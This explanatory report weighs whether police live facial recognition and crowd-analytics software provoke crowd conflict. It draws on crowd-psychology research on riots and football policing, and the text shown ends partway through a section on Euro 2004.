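# Does blanket automated surveillance of crowds provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent?

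## What is the claim, and what does automated crowd surveillance do?

Automated crowd surveillance uses cameras and software to monitor people at football matches, carnivals, protests and other large gatherings. Police use it mostly to find particular people, and event organisers use it to spot places where a crowd is growing dangerously dense. Blanket surveillance, which its critics call indiscriminate, monitors everyone present, whatever they have done, while targeted surveillance covers particular people for a stated reason.

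Most objections to blanket surveillance concern privacy, but crowd psychology raises another, that watching everybody might cause the disorder police hope to prevent. The idea goes back to work on police tactics by Reicher, Stott and colleagues. *An integrated approach to crowd psychology and public order policing* (2004) argued that when police respond to the violence of a few people by clamping down on the whole crowd, the whole crowd comes to see them as hostile and illegitimate, and people who had opposed violence may then side with those who are fighting. In the BBC's *The myth of the mob*, Reicher said the trouble with believing that crowds are inherently violent is that "it might become true".

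Reicher was talking about how officers treat crowds, not about cameras. Getting from one to the other takes five steps:

1. Police monitor everyone in the crowd.
2. People in the crowd notice.
3. They read the monitoring as suspicion of them all.
4. They come to see themselves as one group, with the police as its opponent.
5. Some of them support confrontation with the police, or join in.

The claim needs all five. For example, a crowd has no reason to unite in resentment if its members don't notice the cameras, or notice them and don't mind.

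British police forces use facial recognition openly, but people may still not notice it. Under its *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), British Transport Police, which patrols the railways, puts up signs and mounts the camera on a bright yellow mast. Yet after the force had scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations, the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch argued in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that travellers had probably gone through the check "without even realising".

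How people interpret the cameras once they see them is a separate question. The transport police decide station by station whether to make announcements, partly because these might cause "apprehension" that the entire station is under surveillance. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) reports that few passers-by appeared concerned at one operation in Victoria, central London, on a Monday in May. But shoppers and office workers are not a crowd in the psychologists' sense, because they have no common cause and nothing that would make them feel that one person's stop concerned them all.

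The claim relies on psychology to explain how private annoyance turns into a united crowd. According to the leading theory of crowd conflict, the elaborated social identity model (ESIM), a crowd's identity, and therefore its behaviour, changes through its dealings with other groups, usually the police. No known study has followed a scanned crowd through all five steps, so the evidence is piecemeal, and much of it comes from policing that involved no software.

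### How live facial recognition works

Live facial recognition (LFR) is software that compares every face passing a camera with a watchlist of people police want to find, and immediately alerts officers to likely matches. London's watchlist holds about 17,000 people, according to Reuters, and most of the pictures are custody photographs. Under the College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, the national guidance for forces in England and Wales, police can also look for people who are not on the run, such as those under football banning orders, to keep them out of an area. Officers load the images into the system no more than 24 hours before an operation, under the College's *Watchlist* guidance.

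A senior officer, normally a superintendent or above, authorises each operation. The cameras cover a fixed stretch of pavement or station concourse, which police call the zone of recognition. As people walk through it, the software finds each face in the video and converts its features into a biometric template, a set of numbers that represents the face. It then compares this template with those on the watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score. Big Brother Watch explains that police set a threshold, and a score above it produces an alert. The Home Office defines an alert the same way in its *IE Facial Recognition Policy*.

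If police set that threshold low, the software catches more of the people on the watchlist but also raises more false alerts, which flag strangers who resemble someone on the list. A higher threshold reduces false alerts but misses more people on the list. The transport police warn that the system may make more of both errors when the zone is busy.

An alert shows an operator pictures of the face from the street and the face from the list, and a nearby officer makes the final decision on whether to approach the person. The transport police tell their officers that an alert alone cannot justify an arrest, a search or detention, but that they should generally speak to the person if a review supports the alert.

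For everyone else the biometric check ends within moments, because the software deletes the template of anyone who does not match. But the transport police normally keep the ordinary video for up to 31 days, which might matter more to a protester. The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, also run retrospective facial recognition, which searches existing footage for a face. Statewatch points out in *England* (2026) that police routinely film demonstrations and may search the footage this way later. So a marcher could believe that the police delete templates and still expect to be identified.

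Police use of live facial recognition (LFR) is growing quickly. The Met scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025, according to Reuters, and 1.7 million in the first four months of 2026, according to Statewatch. Government funding is set to bring the number of LFR vans in England and Wales to 50. In May 2026 the Met used LFR in a protest operation for what it said was the first time, and in June it announced plans for cameras on lampposts and other street fixtures in the West End and Soho, as SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported.

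### Crowd analytics: counting people

Crowd analytics software estimates density, movement or unusual behaviour from video without necessarily identifying anyone. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (Roy Choudhury, Karmakar and Mitra, 2026) describes the use of a recent example, Drishti, at two Indian events: the Kumbh Mela, a Hindu pilgrimage that draws millions of people, and the victory parade of the cricket team RCB.

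The software draws a box around each person in the video, maps the boxes from overlapping cameras onto a single ground plan to cut out double counting, and divides the number of people in each zone by the zone's area. That gives a density, D, in people per square metre. For every zone the software also keeps the average density μ and the standard deviation σ over the last 30 minutes, and it reports an anomaly when

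|D − μ| > 2.5σ.

A separate model forecasts congestion five minutes ahead.

An "anomaly" here is only a large departure from a zone's own average density. The rule therefore flags a zone that suddenly empties as well as one that suddenly fills, but misses a fight that leaves the density unchanged. It can also miss a steady build-up. Once a zone has been filling at a constant rate for half an hour, its density is only about 1.7 standard deviations above its average, however fast people are arriving, so the alarm has to come from the forecast instead.

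Roy Choudhury and colleagues report that 89% of the anomalies Drishti flagged were real and that it caught 93% of the real ones, which gives a combined score (F1) of 0.91. The five-minute forecasts were off by 8.3% on average. The counts themselves are much rougher. Their average error was 3.2 people per square metre, at events where the density ran from 0.5 to 9.8, so a reading of five could mean a comfortable two or a crushing eight. (The forecasts probably look better than the counts because the team scored them against the system's own density readings.)

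Rough counts can still be useful. On the main bathing day of the Kumbh Mela, Drishti flagged a build-up on one approach route 11 minutes before it would have become unmanageable, and organisers sent pilgrims another way. Fourteen guards reached the spot within 2.1 minutes, compared with an average of 7.8 minutes under manual coordination at earlier festivals. The system's general time saving is less clear, because the paper's abstract gives 34% and its results section 69%. Roy Choudhury and colleagues attribute the difference to later improvements.

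None of this requires anyone's name or face, and nearly everyone in a crowd shares the organisers' goal of avoiding a crush, so people are unlikely to take a head count as an accusation. But Drishti also looks for missing people. It stores a template of each face that its cameras pick out, for up to 30 minutes, and searches those templates for a match to a photograph that a relative has uploaded. Police LFR instead stores a short list of faces and discards the crowd's. Across the two events, 345 searches produced 66 matches, and helpers recovered 53 people. Those are good results, but they depend on a crowd-safety tool briefly holding biometric data on the crowd at large.

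Counting people and identifying them are easier to separate on paper than in a working system. Someone looking at a camera cannot tell which software is processing the footage. Counting can also change what people see on the ground, because Drishti directs guards towards the densest zones. Their arrival looks like help at a pilgrimage, but at a tense protest, a line of officers turning up for no visible reason might look like the start of a crackdown. That last point is a guess from the theory, and nobody measured it at either event.

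United Nations guidance makes roughly the same distinction. *Model Protocol for Law Enforcement Officials to Promote and Protect Human Rights* (Voule, 2024), written by the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of assembly, rules out digital technology that profiles or remotely identifies people during protests. A later toolkit rejects any "blanket authorization" of such technology but accepts some uses that help an assembly go ahead, including certain kinds of estimate, according to Biometric Update's *UN says law enforcement should not use biometrics to surveil protestors*.

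### What "indiscriminate" can mean

The word "indiscriminate" is confusing in this debate because people use it for different things. Privacy International's *New UN High Commissioner report highlights the impact new technologies have on the right to protest* relays a call to prohibit "indiscriminate and untargeted surveillance" of assemblies, where the word means watching everyone. It can also describe stops, where officers question or search people throughout a crowd with no particular reason to pick them, or the use of force. According to a University of Sussex account of crowd research, the chief inspector of constabulary, who reviews how police forces perform, recommended in 2009 that they reject the "disproportionate and indiscriminate use of force", citing research by Reicher, Stott and John Drury.

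Police can scan a whole crowd and stop very few people in it. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) records that cameras in the city centre scanned 34,400 faces against a watchlist of 8,684 on 29 December 2025, leading to 11 alerts and three arrests. The surveillance was blanket, but the software flagged only about one face in 3,100 and gave officers no reason to stop anybody else. A defender of live facial recognition can fairly call that the opposite of a mass stop. Big Brother Watch replies that such checks risk producing "a nation of suspects". Its objection is to the scanning itself, so a low number of stops does not answer it.

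Handheld devices also mix blanket and targeted surveillance. In November 2026, Big Brother Watch (2026) responded to news that 100 Met officers were trialling them. An officer scans one chosen person rather than everyone on the street, which is closer to targeted surveillance. But each scan is also a face-to-face encounter, and enough of them in one crowd could amount to widespread stops.

Evidence that people turn on police who use force against everyone makes it worth testing whether they also turn on police who point a camera at everyone, but it does not show that they do.

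### Provoke, deter or keep away

The claim that blanket surveillance provokes conflict extends the crowd psychologists' theory from batons and cordons to cameras. Police forces mostly expect the reverse. British Transport Police list securing an area "to better deter those who may pose a threat from attending" among their uses of live facial recognition (LFR). Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, argues more broadly that policing will fail unless it can "keep pace with criminals through technology", as quoted in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, he credited LFR with removing thousands of wanted offenders from the streets. Police often don't distinguish removal from deterrence, but they are different mechanisms. Deterrence, like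 provocation, works only on people who know about the cameras, while removal also works on people who don't.

Civil liberties groups tend to predict a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activity because they fear being watched. Zalnieriute (2024) argues in *Power and Protest* that protesters have long relied on anonymity, and that facial recognition leaves them to choose between wearing a mask, which may get them arrested, and showing their face, which may get them identified. The transport police also warn in their own policy that live facial recognition at a protest may deter people from exercising their rights of free association and expression.

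This account conflicts with the psychologists'. Zalnieriute argues that surveillance breaks a protest's collective image down into separate people whom the state can find and punish, whereas in the ESIM, common treatment by the police binds separate people together. Perhaps the effect depends on whether people feel watched as a group, which might unite them, or sought as individuals, which might scatter them.

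| Prediction | Who tends to hold it | Effect on attendance | Effect on trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance provokes | Crowd psychologists, by extension of their theory | Little change | More clashes with police, some involving people who came peacefully |
| Surveillance deters | Police forces | Fewer troublemakers | Less violence and crime |
| Surveillance keeps people away | Civil liberties groups | Fewer peaceful participants | Could go either way |

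It is hard to tell these apart using the usual police statistics. LFR is designed to find wanted people, so a rise in arrests at a scanned event is not a sign of disorder. A quiet event may mean that the cameras deterred violent people, or that they deterred much of the crowd. And if cautious people stay at home while the most committed still come, trouble per person could rise even though the cameras provoked nobody.

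## How does a peaceful crowd turn against the police?

Anyone who thinks surveillance provokes disorder has to explain how people who came to march or watch a match end up fighting the police. Crowd researchers have debated this for more than a century, mostly over cases where police used horses and batons, and the oldest explanation gives the police no role.

### The crowd as a mob

One answer is that simply being in a crowd makes people lose their reason. The French writer Gustave Le Bon popularised this idea in 1895, when his country's elites feared a socialist revolution. Stott (2009), in *Crowd Psychology & Public Order Policing*, a review for the police inspectorate, breaks Le Bon's theory into three mechanisms. The first is submergence, in which people supposedly lose their individual identity because they are anonymous. Submergence leads to the second, suggestibility, a hypnotic state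 in which people are open to any idea or feeling. The third is contagion, the unchecked spread of those ideas and feelings through the crowd. According to the theory, this is how people who behave well alone come to act like barbarians in a crowd.

Le Bon's theory implies that police should treat every crowd as a single dangerous body and be ready to use force on it. Stott found that public-order training in England and Wales still relied on the theory in 2009. Defence lawyers have also argued it in court. Two men who beat a truck driver during the 1992 Los Angeles riots used it and escaped the most serious charges, according to Discover's *Collective Behavior and Why Some Crowds Get Out of Control*, but it worked less well after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

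The theory has also done badly in laboratory studies. Its modern version, deindividuation theory, holds that anonymity makes people less aware of themselves and so more likely to break rules. In 1998 the psychologists Postmes and Spears pooled 60 independent studies. *Why do people riot?* (Willmott, Long and colleagues, 2024) explains that the pooled results showed anonymous people tending to conform to the norms of their situation, with little sign that they had lost their sense of self. On this evidence, anonymity strengthens a crowd's existing norms, including restraint, so removing it with facial recognition would not necessarily calm people.

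### St Pauls, 1980

Stephen Reicher found a similar pattern in a real riot. On 2 April 1980, police raided the Black and White café in the St Pauls district of Bristol, England. A crowd attacked the officers and drove them out of the area, which had no police until they returned with reinforcements. The crowd seems to have chosen the police as its target, since a mob without reason would presumably have attacked whatever was nearest.

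The St Pauls rioters were selective about their targets. *Crowd policing, police legitimacy and identity* (Radburn, 2017) recounts Reicher's evidence, including one participant's account that after a few bricks flew at the police "everybody started doing it", but when someone smashed a bus window, people called the culprit an idiot and nobody copied it. The crowd also left officers alone once the officers were outside St Pauls. Besides the police, rioters attacked financial institutions and symbols of luxury, according to The Open University's *Social identities and the dynamics of crowds*. Reicher connected these targets to what being from St Pauls meant to the people involved, which included being oppressed by the police, exploited by financial institutions and poor in an affluent society.

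Stephen Reicher concluded that people in a crowd keep their sense of self but shift from thinking as individuals to thinking as members of a group. This shift also explains how a crowd without leaders or a plan can agree on what to do. People watch others who seem to belong and copy what fits their idea of the group, which in the St Pauls riot included stoning a police officer but not a bus.

Reicher later acknowledged that the study could suggest that people in St Pauls simply had a violent identity, and that it did little to explain how the police and the crowd changed each other during the day. The rioters already resented the police when the raid began, so researchers needed to study a crowd that had started out peaceful to explain how a peaceful crowd turns against the police.

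### How police action can change a crowd

Reicher's *The Battle of Westminster* (1996) analyses a student march on 24 November 1988 against government plans to replace grants with loans. Organisers had agreed a route with the police, but many marchers left it and headed for Parliament over Westminster Bridge, where police blocked their way. The marchers believed they had a democratic right to lobby their MPs, while the police thought anyone on the bridge had already broken the agreement.

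At first the students walked in small groups of friends with little sense of unity, and most saw the police as neutral. After officers treated everyone on the bridge alike, marchers began to see the police as agents of the government and themselves as one group. "We were a united force against them as a united force," one of them said.

The ESIM generalises from cases like this. Drury (2025), in *The Psychology of Crowd Behaviour*, a review by one of its developers, begins with two circumstances that must already exist. The police and the crowd disagree about what the crowd is doing, and the police have enough power to impose their view. Conflict can then develop like this:

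1. A mixed crowd gathers, and most people in it think they are acting lawfully.
2. The police see a single dangerous mass, perhaps because a few people have caused trouble.
3. They act against everyone, for example by charging or dispersing the crowd.
4. People who had little in common now share the same fate, and begin to see themselves as one group with the police as its opponent.
5. They expect others in the group to back them up, which makes them feel able to resist. Researchers call this empowerment.
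6. Their resistance confirms the police view of the crowd, so officers use more force, and more people come to resent them.

A peaceful crowd turns against the police mainly when people see police action as both illegitimate and aimed at everybody. They then feel entitled to resist and have a reason to do so together. A brutal arrest might anger the people standing nearby without uniting the whole crowd. An order to clear a burning station affects everyone but gives nobody a reason to fight the police.

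Disasters show that a shared fate can unite strangers even when they have no opponent. After the London bombings of July 2005, survivors in the Underground carriages described being "all in the same boat" with other commuters, though they had felt no unity with them before the explosions. They shared water and gave first aid. Drury also describes a false alarm in which hundreds of people thought terrorists were attacking them but had no common understanding of the threat. Their sense of unity was patchy, and so was the help they gave one another.

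Scanning every face treats everyone in a crowd alike, but people may not experience it as something happening to all of them. A scan is easier to miss than a baton charge because it takes only a moment and, for most people, has no visible result.

Drury says the conditions for this kind of escalation are "relatively rare", and that most crowds, including most protests, involve no conflict. The ESIM therefore can't support a prediction that every heavily policed event will end in a riot.

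### The poll tax demonstration, 31 March 1990

Margaret Thatcher's government was about to introduce the poll tax, a flat local tax on each adult, in England and Wales. More than 200,000 people marched against it from Kennington Park to Trafalgar Square in central London, according to Special Branch Files' *The Poll Tax ‘Riot’*. The Metropolitan Police expected trouble, and an earlier memo had implied that far-left agitators were stirring up conflict with the police.

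Stott and Drury (2000), in *Crowds, context and identity*, studied the march by observing it and talking to those involved. They found that the marchers at first saw themselves as peaceful opponents of an unjust tax, and the great majority kept their distance from those who wanted a fight. Stott and Reicher (1998), in *Crowd action as intergroup process*, interviewed 26 police officers trained in public order. The officers knew that crowds were mixed, but once fighting broke out they regarded everyone in them as equally dangerous.

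The trouble began when some marchers sat down in Whitehall, the street that runs past Downing Street to Trafalgar Square. Accounts differ on what happened next. Danny Burns, who campaigned against the tax, wrote that 300 people sat down, mounted riot police charged them with batons, and the crowd then fought back. People who were there told The Independent that protesters refused to move, police started making arrests, and the crowd threw missiles at the officers.

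The Met's own review put the change in mood at about the same time, acknowledging that the arrival of mounted police "coincided with the demonstrators becoming increasingly hostile" (quoted in Statewatch's *Metropolitan Police Trafalgar Square debriefing report*, 1991). Statewatch takes this as an admission that tactical errors inflamed the crowd. But "coincided" could also mean that commanders sent the horses because the crowd was already turning. The ESIM fits only if the police action came before most of the hostility. Both of the protesters' accounts put it first, but the police wording doesn't establish the order.

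Horse and baton charges hit people who had nothing to do with the sit-down, and on three occasions police drove vans at speed through the crowd. Protesters said the vans injured people, which the Met denied. Stott and Drury found that as the marchers' situation changed, so did their view of themselves. They had begun the day as opponents of a tax, but many now saw themselves as a group under attack from the police. Most people in the crowd came to accept fighting back, which they had earlier rejected.

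Chris Bambery, who was in Trafalgar Square, told The Independent that he saw police charging up Whitehall but didn't know what had happened at Downing Street. The crowd ran at the officers, and the riot police ran away. This fits the theory quite well, because people who saw the police charging at all of them could join in without any view on the original sit-down. It also suggests that the crowd's courage came partly from watching the police retreat. Another marcher remembered feeling "protected and untouchable" in such a strong group, although she seems to have been describing the march before the fighting started. If so, some of the crowd's empowerment came from its size and its cause rather than from anything the police did.

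The violence spread through the West End, and by the end of the day 113 people had been injured and police had made 339 arrests. The ESIM can explain why marchers fought officers in Whitehall, but not so easily why people looted shops streets away after the police had scattered the crowd.

Police can treat a crowd as one dangerous mass without believing that it is one. According to the Met's review, officers under different commands often did not know what tactics other units were using, and the control room was so overloaded that its computers took more than five minutes to respond. Stott and Reicher also noticed that riot tactics make it very hard for officers to tell people apart. Confusion, as well as prejudice, could therefore lead police to charge a crowd indiscriminately.

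### How strong is the evidence?

Stott told the inspectorate in 2009 that the evidence for the social identity approach was "at present unchallenged in the scientific literature". He was not a neutral judge of this strong claim, since he and a few colleagues had developed the model and done much of the research behind it. They mainly observed events, collected documents and interviewed the people involved. This is probably the only way to learn what a marcher thought on Westminster Bridge, but it has drawbacks.

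The best-known studies concern crowds that ended up fighting. To know whether indiscriminate policing causes conflict, researchers also need cases in which police treated everyone alike and no conflict followed. Comparisons of football tournaments with different styles of policing come closer to testing this. Interviews after a riot also depend on people's memories and honesty, and someone who threw a bottle has a reason to say that the police started it.

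The reasons rioters give may depend on when they give them, as in two studies of the 2011 riots in England that Willmott and colleagues describe. The riots began after police shot dead Mark Duggan, a 29-year-old Black man, in London. Researchers led from the London School of Economics later interviewed more than 270 rioters, 85% of whom said policing was an important or very important cause. Willmott and Ioannou analysed a smaller set of accounts that people gave while they were still taking part. These people mentioned looting most often as a motive, although many also wanted revenge on the police and the government.

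The results do not directly contradict each other, because people can loot for money in a riot they think the police caused. Even so, the ESIM studies depend heavily on participants' own accounts, which may become more political with time.

Drury describes a later study that avoids part of this problem. Vestergren and colleagues followed an environmental campaign for 18 months, returning repeatedly instead of relying on a single look back. Local residents and activists saw themselves as very different kinds of people until police forcibly evicted the protesters. Both groups considered the eviction illegitimate and indiscriminate, and they came to see themselves as one group. Some people became more confident and changed what they bought. The changes lasted among people who stayed involved and faded among those who drifted away. The study covers only one campaign, so it cannot show how often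 this happens.

There is also evidence from outside Britain. After police violently broke up the Gezi Park protests in Turkey, groups with a history of conflict, including Kurds and Turkish nationalists, had friendly contact. Protesters proudly adopted the word *çapulcu* ("looter"), which the country's leader had used against them. Drury lists findings consistent with the ESIM from Hong Kong, Chile and North America, and Willmott and colleagues add Australia and France. These findings make it unlikely that the pattern is peculiar to London in the late 1980s, but being consistent with the ESIM is a weak standard, because a riot that began for some other reason could also leave people united against the police.

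### Other explanations

Perhaps a crowd turns violent because violent people join it. In 1924 the psychologist Floyd Allport argued that a person in a crowd behaves as he would alone, "only more so", so a violent crowd is a gathering of violent individuals. Politicians tend to like this explanation. David Cameron, then prime minister, called the 2011 riots "criminality, pure and simple", and early court figures seemed to support him. Of about 2,000 people who appeared in court within eight weeks, 76% already had a conviction or caution, and the average was 11 previous convictions.

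But these were the people police could catch quickly. As Willmott and colleagues point out, officers looking at CCTV are more likely to recognise someone they have arrested before. In other analyses, gang members made up only about 13% of those involved, far fewer than ministers had suggested. Facial recognition could worsen the bias towards people already known to police. If police compare riot footage with custody photographs, the software can only name people whose pictures they already hold, so the rioters they identify will look like habitual criminals even if most rioters were not.

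Some people come to protests looking for a fight, as some did at the poll tax march, and the ESIM is consistent with this. But Allport's theory can't explain why people who disapproved of them at lunchtime were fighting alongside them by late afternoon.

The sociologists Randall Collins and Anne Nassauer look instead at the moments before violence. Collins argues that most people find face-to-face violence difficult because confrontation makes them tense and afraid, and that they tend to attack when the other side suddenly looks weak. Whitehall fits this account too, since the crowd ran forward and the riot police fled. So do the Met's communication failures, which left units confused about what others were doing.

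Stott and Radburn (2020), in *Understanding crowd conflict*, argue that the immediate situation is central to whether a protest turns into widespread confrontation. But they think people's actions also depend on which group they believe they belong to and what the police have done to that group before. The 2011 riots followed years of what Stott and Radburn call over-zealous policing, as well as economic inequality. They note that some researchers in this tradition believe the immediate situation is enough to explain the outcome.

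The two theories have different implications for cameras. If the immediate situation explains everything, surveillance can provoke violence only by changing what happens on the street, for instance when an alert sends officers pushing into a packed crowd. The ESIM allows for a less direct effect, in which people resent the scanning and so interpret the next police movement more harshly. These predictions are inferences from the two theories, and neither group of researchers made them.

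A crowd may also turn on the police because the police have lost control. In the first part of London to riot in 2011, people saw that the crowd had the upper hand, and previously hostile groups put aside their quarrels to attack officers together. Rioting then spread, partly because people elsewhere had learned that the police were vulnerable. According to Willmott and colleagues, the lack of a police response also seems to have allowed further disorder. Police weakness, almost the opposite of a heavy-handed charge, empowered these crowds. These cases are the strongest reason to think that simply withdrawing officers would not keep every crowd peaceful.

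Reviews since 2020 generally favour the ESIM over the alternatives, but make weaker claims for it than Stott did in 2009. Stott and Radburn reject the idea of the irrational mob and say that psychology alone cannot explain riots. Willmott and colleagues think the evidence is strongest for newer theories such as the ESIM. They also note that critics fault the ESIM for neglecting poverty and unemployment, and conclude that no single theory accounts for every rioter. *With us for us or against us* (2026) extends the study of group relations to concerts, religious gatherings and emergencies, and to safety staff as well as police.

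### Who decides whether the police are being fair?

Procedural justice theory, which the American psychologist Tom Tyler and others applied to policing, is one account of how people judge legitimacy. It holds that people cooperate with the police and obey the law when officers treat them fairly, partly because fair treatment signals that they are respected members of the community. An earlier theorist, Leventhal, listed the tests people use to judge whether a procedure is fair, including consistency, freedom from bias, accurate information and a way to correct mistakes. It would be reasonable to apply these tests to a face-matching system.

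Researchers have mostly applied the theory to encounters between one officer and one member of the public, such as a traffic stop. Radburn argued that crowds are different because people also judge how police treat a group, and their opinion may depend on whose group it is. He tested this in an online experiment in which 103 people watched the same 27-second news clip of mounted police charging protesters in London.

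Before the clip, each participant was told that the marchers belonged to an organisation chosen at random from three: the English Defence League (EDL), a far-right street movement; the National Union of Students (NUS); and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of unions. Everyone also read that the organisers had called their march peaceful and the police response heavy-handed. Participants then rated the police from 1 to 7.

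| Average rating | EDL | NUS | TUC | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The police acted fairly | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 | Yes |
| I identify with the police | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 | Yes |
| I would feel obliged to obey them | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.9 | No |
| I would cooperate with them | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.1 | No |

Viewers all saw the same police horse charge, but thought it fairer when they believed it was aimed at the far right, a group they did not identify with. People who rated the police as fairer were also more willing to cooperate with them, and how strongly they identified with the police accounted for most of that link. However, Radburn measured all of these opinions at the same time, so he could not tell which came first. People may have rated the police as fairer because they already sided with them.

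The experiment was also small. Radburn calculated that he would have needed 158 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably and 967 for a small one, so the two differences that missed significance may still be real. Despite random allocation, the three groups held somewhat different views of the police before they saw the clip, and he had to correct for this statistically. The participants only watched a clip on a screen and gave opinions about the police, so the study can't show that unfair treatment would have made them fight.

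It does show quite clearly that the same police action can look fair or unfair depending on who it is directed at. Stott and Radburn make the same point about crowd policing more generally. This limits what police can learn from surveying the general public about facial recognition. A shopper who dislikes football fans may be happy to see them scanned on the way to a match, but the fans' opinion is the one that matters for the theory.

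## Does the style of policing change how football crowds behave?

Football tournaments are the nearest thing crowd researchers have to an experiment, because the same supporters travel from city to city and meet police who handle them differently. Most of the research has followed England fans, whose riots abroad in the 1980s led people to call hooliganism "the English disease". Clifford Stott studied them at several tournaments from 1990 onwards. *A New Agenda for Football Crowd Management* (Pearson and Stott, 2022) brings those studies together and is the fullest account of the evidence, though Stott produced much of that evidence himself.

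### Sardinia, 1990

England played their group matches at the 1990 World Cup on the Italian island of Sardinia. The authorities expected trouble and sent around 7,000 police officers there. Stott found that almost all the England fans had come to drink, sing and watch football. Police sometimes broke up peaceful groups singing outside bars, apparently mistaking the singing for hooliganism.

After England's first match at the 1990 World Cup, thousands of fans walked to Cagliari station because there were no buses, but the last trains had gone. Some locals provoked a minor scuffle, and police charged the whole crowd with batons. By the second match, against the Netherlands, many fans saw the police as unjust and felt entitled to resist them. More than 6,000 marched towards the stadium, police intervened, and the march became a riot.

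The British sports minister, Colin Moynihan, praised the Italian police for "swift, tough and decisive action". Stott and Reicher thought such policing could be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it may give the real hooligans influence they would otherwise lack. But Sardinia was a single case, and we can't know how the same fans would have behaved under gentler policing.

### France, 1998

England's first match at the 1998 World Cup in France was against Tunisia in Marseille, a port city with a large population of North African heritage. Two days before the match, fights broke out between England fans and local youths, most of them Tunisia supporters, while the police were largely absent. The next day, a couple of dozen England fans exchanged missiles with Tunisia supporters. Riot police responded with tear gas and a baton charge that also scattered thousands of England fans who were drinking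 peacefully at the other end of the old port. The violence continued through the day of the match.

Pearson and Stott identify two opposite mistakes by the police, who did too little when locals attacked England fans and then used force on everybody. Fans who had nothing to do with the first fights came to see those who fought back as defending the group.

About 82% of the people arrested had no record of football-related offences, which makes it hard to blame the riot on a gang of known hooligans. The figure doesn't prove that ordinary fans turned violent, because police who charge a crowd indiscriminately may also arrest people who have done nothing.

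England's next match, against Romania in Toulouse, drew largely the same fans, who drank roughly the same amount of beer. A senior British officer had warned that more hooligans were on their way, yet the match passed without a major incident. Local gangs didn't attack the fans in Toulouse, and the police didn't try to clear the streets by force. Because the locals and the police both behaved differently, the comparison can't show how much the policing mattered.

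Scotland's three matches were also almost free of trouble, although Scotland fans drank heavily too. In Bordeaux a large, drunken crowd of them sat down outside a pub and blocked a main road, and the police left them alone. When a Scotland fan became violent or provocative, others told him off or restrained him, sometimes roughly. Researchers call it self-regulation when crowd members restrain one another without police action. Scotland fans did this partly to set themselves apart from the English. "Once they realize we are not English, they are alright," one said of the local people.

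This is weaker evidence than Toulouse, since the police may have been relaxed about Scotland fans because those fans usually behaved well. Good treatment and good behaviour probably reinforced each other over several tournaments.

### Euro 2000

Belgium and the Netherlands jointly hosted the 2000 European Championship (Euro 2000). Police in the four Dutch host cities and one Belgian host city used low-profile policing, in which officers in ordinary uniform talk to the crowd and riot units stay out of sight. Police in the other three Belgian host cities used high-profile policing, a visible show of riot officers and equipment meant to deter trouble.

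Otto Adang, of the Dutch police academy, and Christine Cuvelier compared the two styles. On almost every match day, and the evening before, observers went to places where fans were gathering. Every 15 minutes they recorded how many fans and police were there, what the officers wore, and how the two groups behaved towards each other. Each team had at least four observers, who were police officers and university students with two days' training (Adang 2012, *International police co-operation around football matches*).

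Disorder was worst at matches that the authorities had rated as normal risk but policed in a high-profile way. Stott and Pearson (2006), in *Football Banning Orders, Proportionality, and Public Order Policing*, report about twice as much disorder at these matches as at similar matches with low-profile policing. At increased-risk matches, the high-profile cities had nearly three times as many visible police as the low-profile cities, but the amount of disorder did not differ significantly.

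The increased-risk result counts against the idea that a show of force deters trouble. It also gives little support to the idea that a show of force provokes trouble, because high-profile policing should then have caused more disorder at these matches too. Pearson and Stott argue that police cause trouble when their presence is out of proportion to the danger. Fans may find rows of riot police reasonable before a match between bitter rivals but insulting before a quiet one. This would account for both results, but so might a difference between the cities. For example, Belgian commanders may have sent out riot squads at "normal-risk" matches because they had seen signs of trouble that the official rating missed.

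Low-profile policing involved talking to fans as well as keeping riot vans out of sight. Pearson and Stott report that police approached fans about as often in both groups of cities, even though the low-profile cities had far fewer officers on the street, so each officer there must have spent much more time talking to people. Observers also rated these officers as more approachable and respectful. Those ratings are weaker evidence than a head count, because the observers could see which style of policing they were judging.

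The best-known contrast concerns England fans. More than 15,000 of them went to Eindhoven, in the Netherlands, for the match against Portugal. Police knew of over 100 hooligans among them, but there was no disorder. Newspapers credited the availability of cannabis, the weak beer, and hooligans saving themselves for the next match, against Germany in Charleroi, Belgium.

In Charleroi, riot police stood apart from the fans in the main square and parked two water cannon in full view before anything had happened. That afternoon a small fight broke out, apparently between English and German fans, and police fired a water cannon in a wide arc across the whole crowd. Television footage shows that fans threw far more missiles after the first burst than before it. This is some of the clearest evidence in the studies that police action came before most of the violence. But it comes from one square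 on one afternoon, and England against Germany was presumably an increased-risk match. Adang and Cuvelier found no overall difference between policing styles at matches of that type.

Belgian police arrested and deported 965 England fans during Euro 2000, while Dutch police arrested six. These figures probably reflect how the Belgian police behaved more than how much disorder there was, though people often quote them as a measure of disorder. In one incident, according to Stott and Pearson, officers fired CS gas into a bar and arrested everyone who came out to escape it. The authorities charged only one of the 965 with an offence. A survey of Belgian gendarmes in *Police expectations and the control of English soccer fans at “Euro 2000”* (Stott, 2003) found that they tended to see England fans as a fairly uniform threat, which would make arrests like these more likely.

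### Euro 2004

After Euro 2000 the British government funded Stott and Adang to study how police elsewhere in Europe handled English fans. They observed 34 matches in nine countries and drew up a model of good practice. One of Portugal's two main police forces, the PSP, which polices the cities, adopted the model for the 2004 European Championship. The other, the GNR, which covers small towns and the countryside, kept to a more traditional style of riot control.

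The PSP planned four levels of response. At the first, pairs of officers in ordinary uniform helped people and watched the mood of the crowd. If that wasn't enough, larger squads carrying helmets tried to settle matters by talking or, at most, pushing. At the third level, they could put the helmets on and draw their batons. Specialist riot units with shields and water cannon waited out of sight as the last resort.

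A research team took 1,896 observational samples of the streets around 14 matches. Uniformed police were visible in just over half of the samples, usually in small numbers. Less than 1% contained any disorder, compared with 10% at Euro 2000. Scientific American's *Taming the Madness of Crowds* reported that police deployed about seven officers for every 100 fans at high-risk matches in Portugal, compared with 50 for every 100 in 2000.

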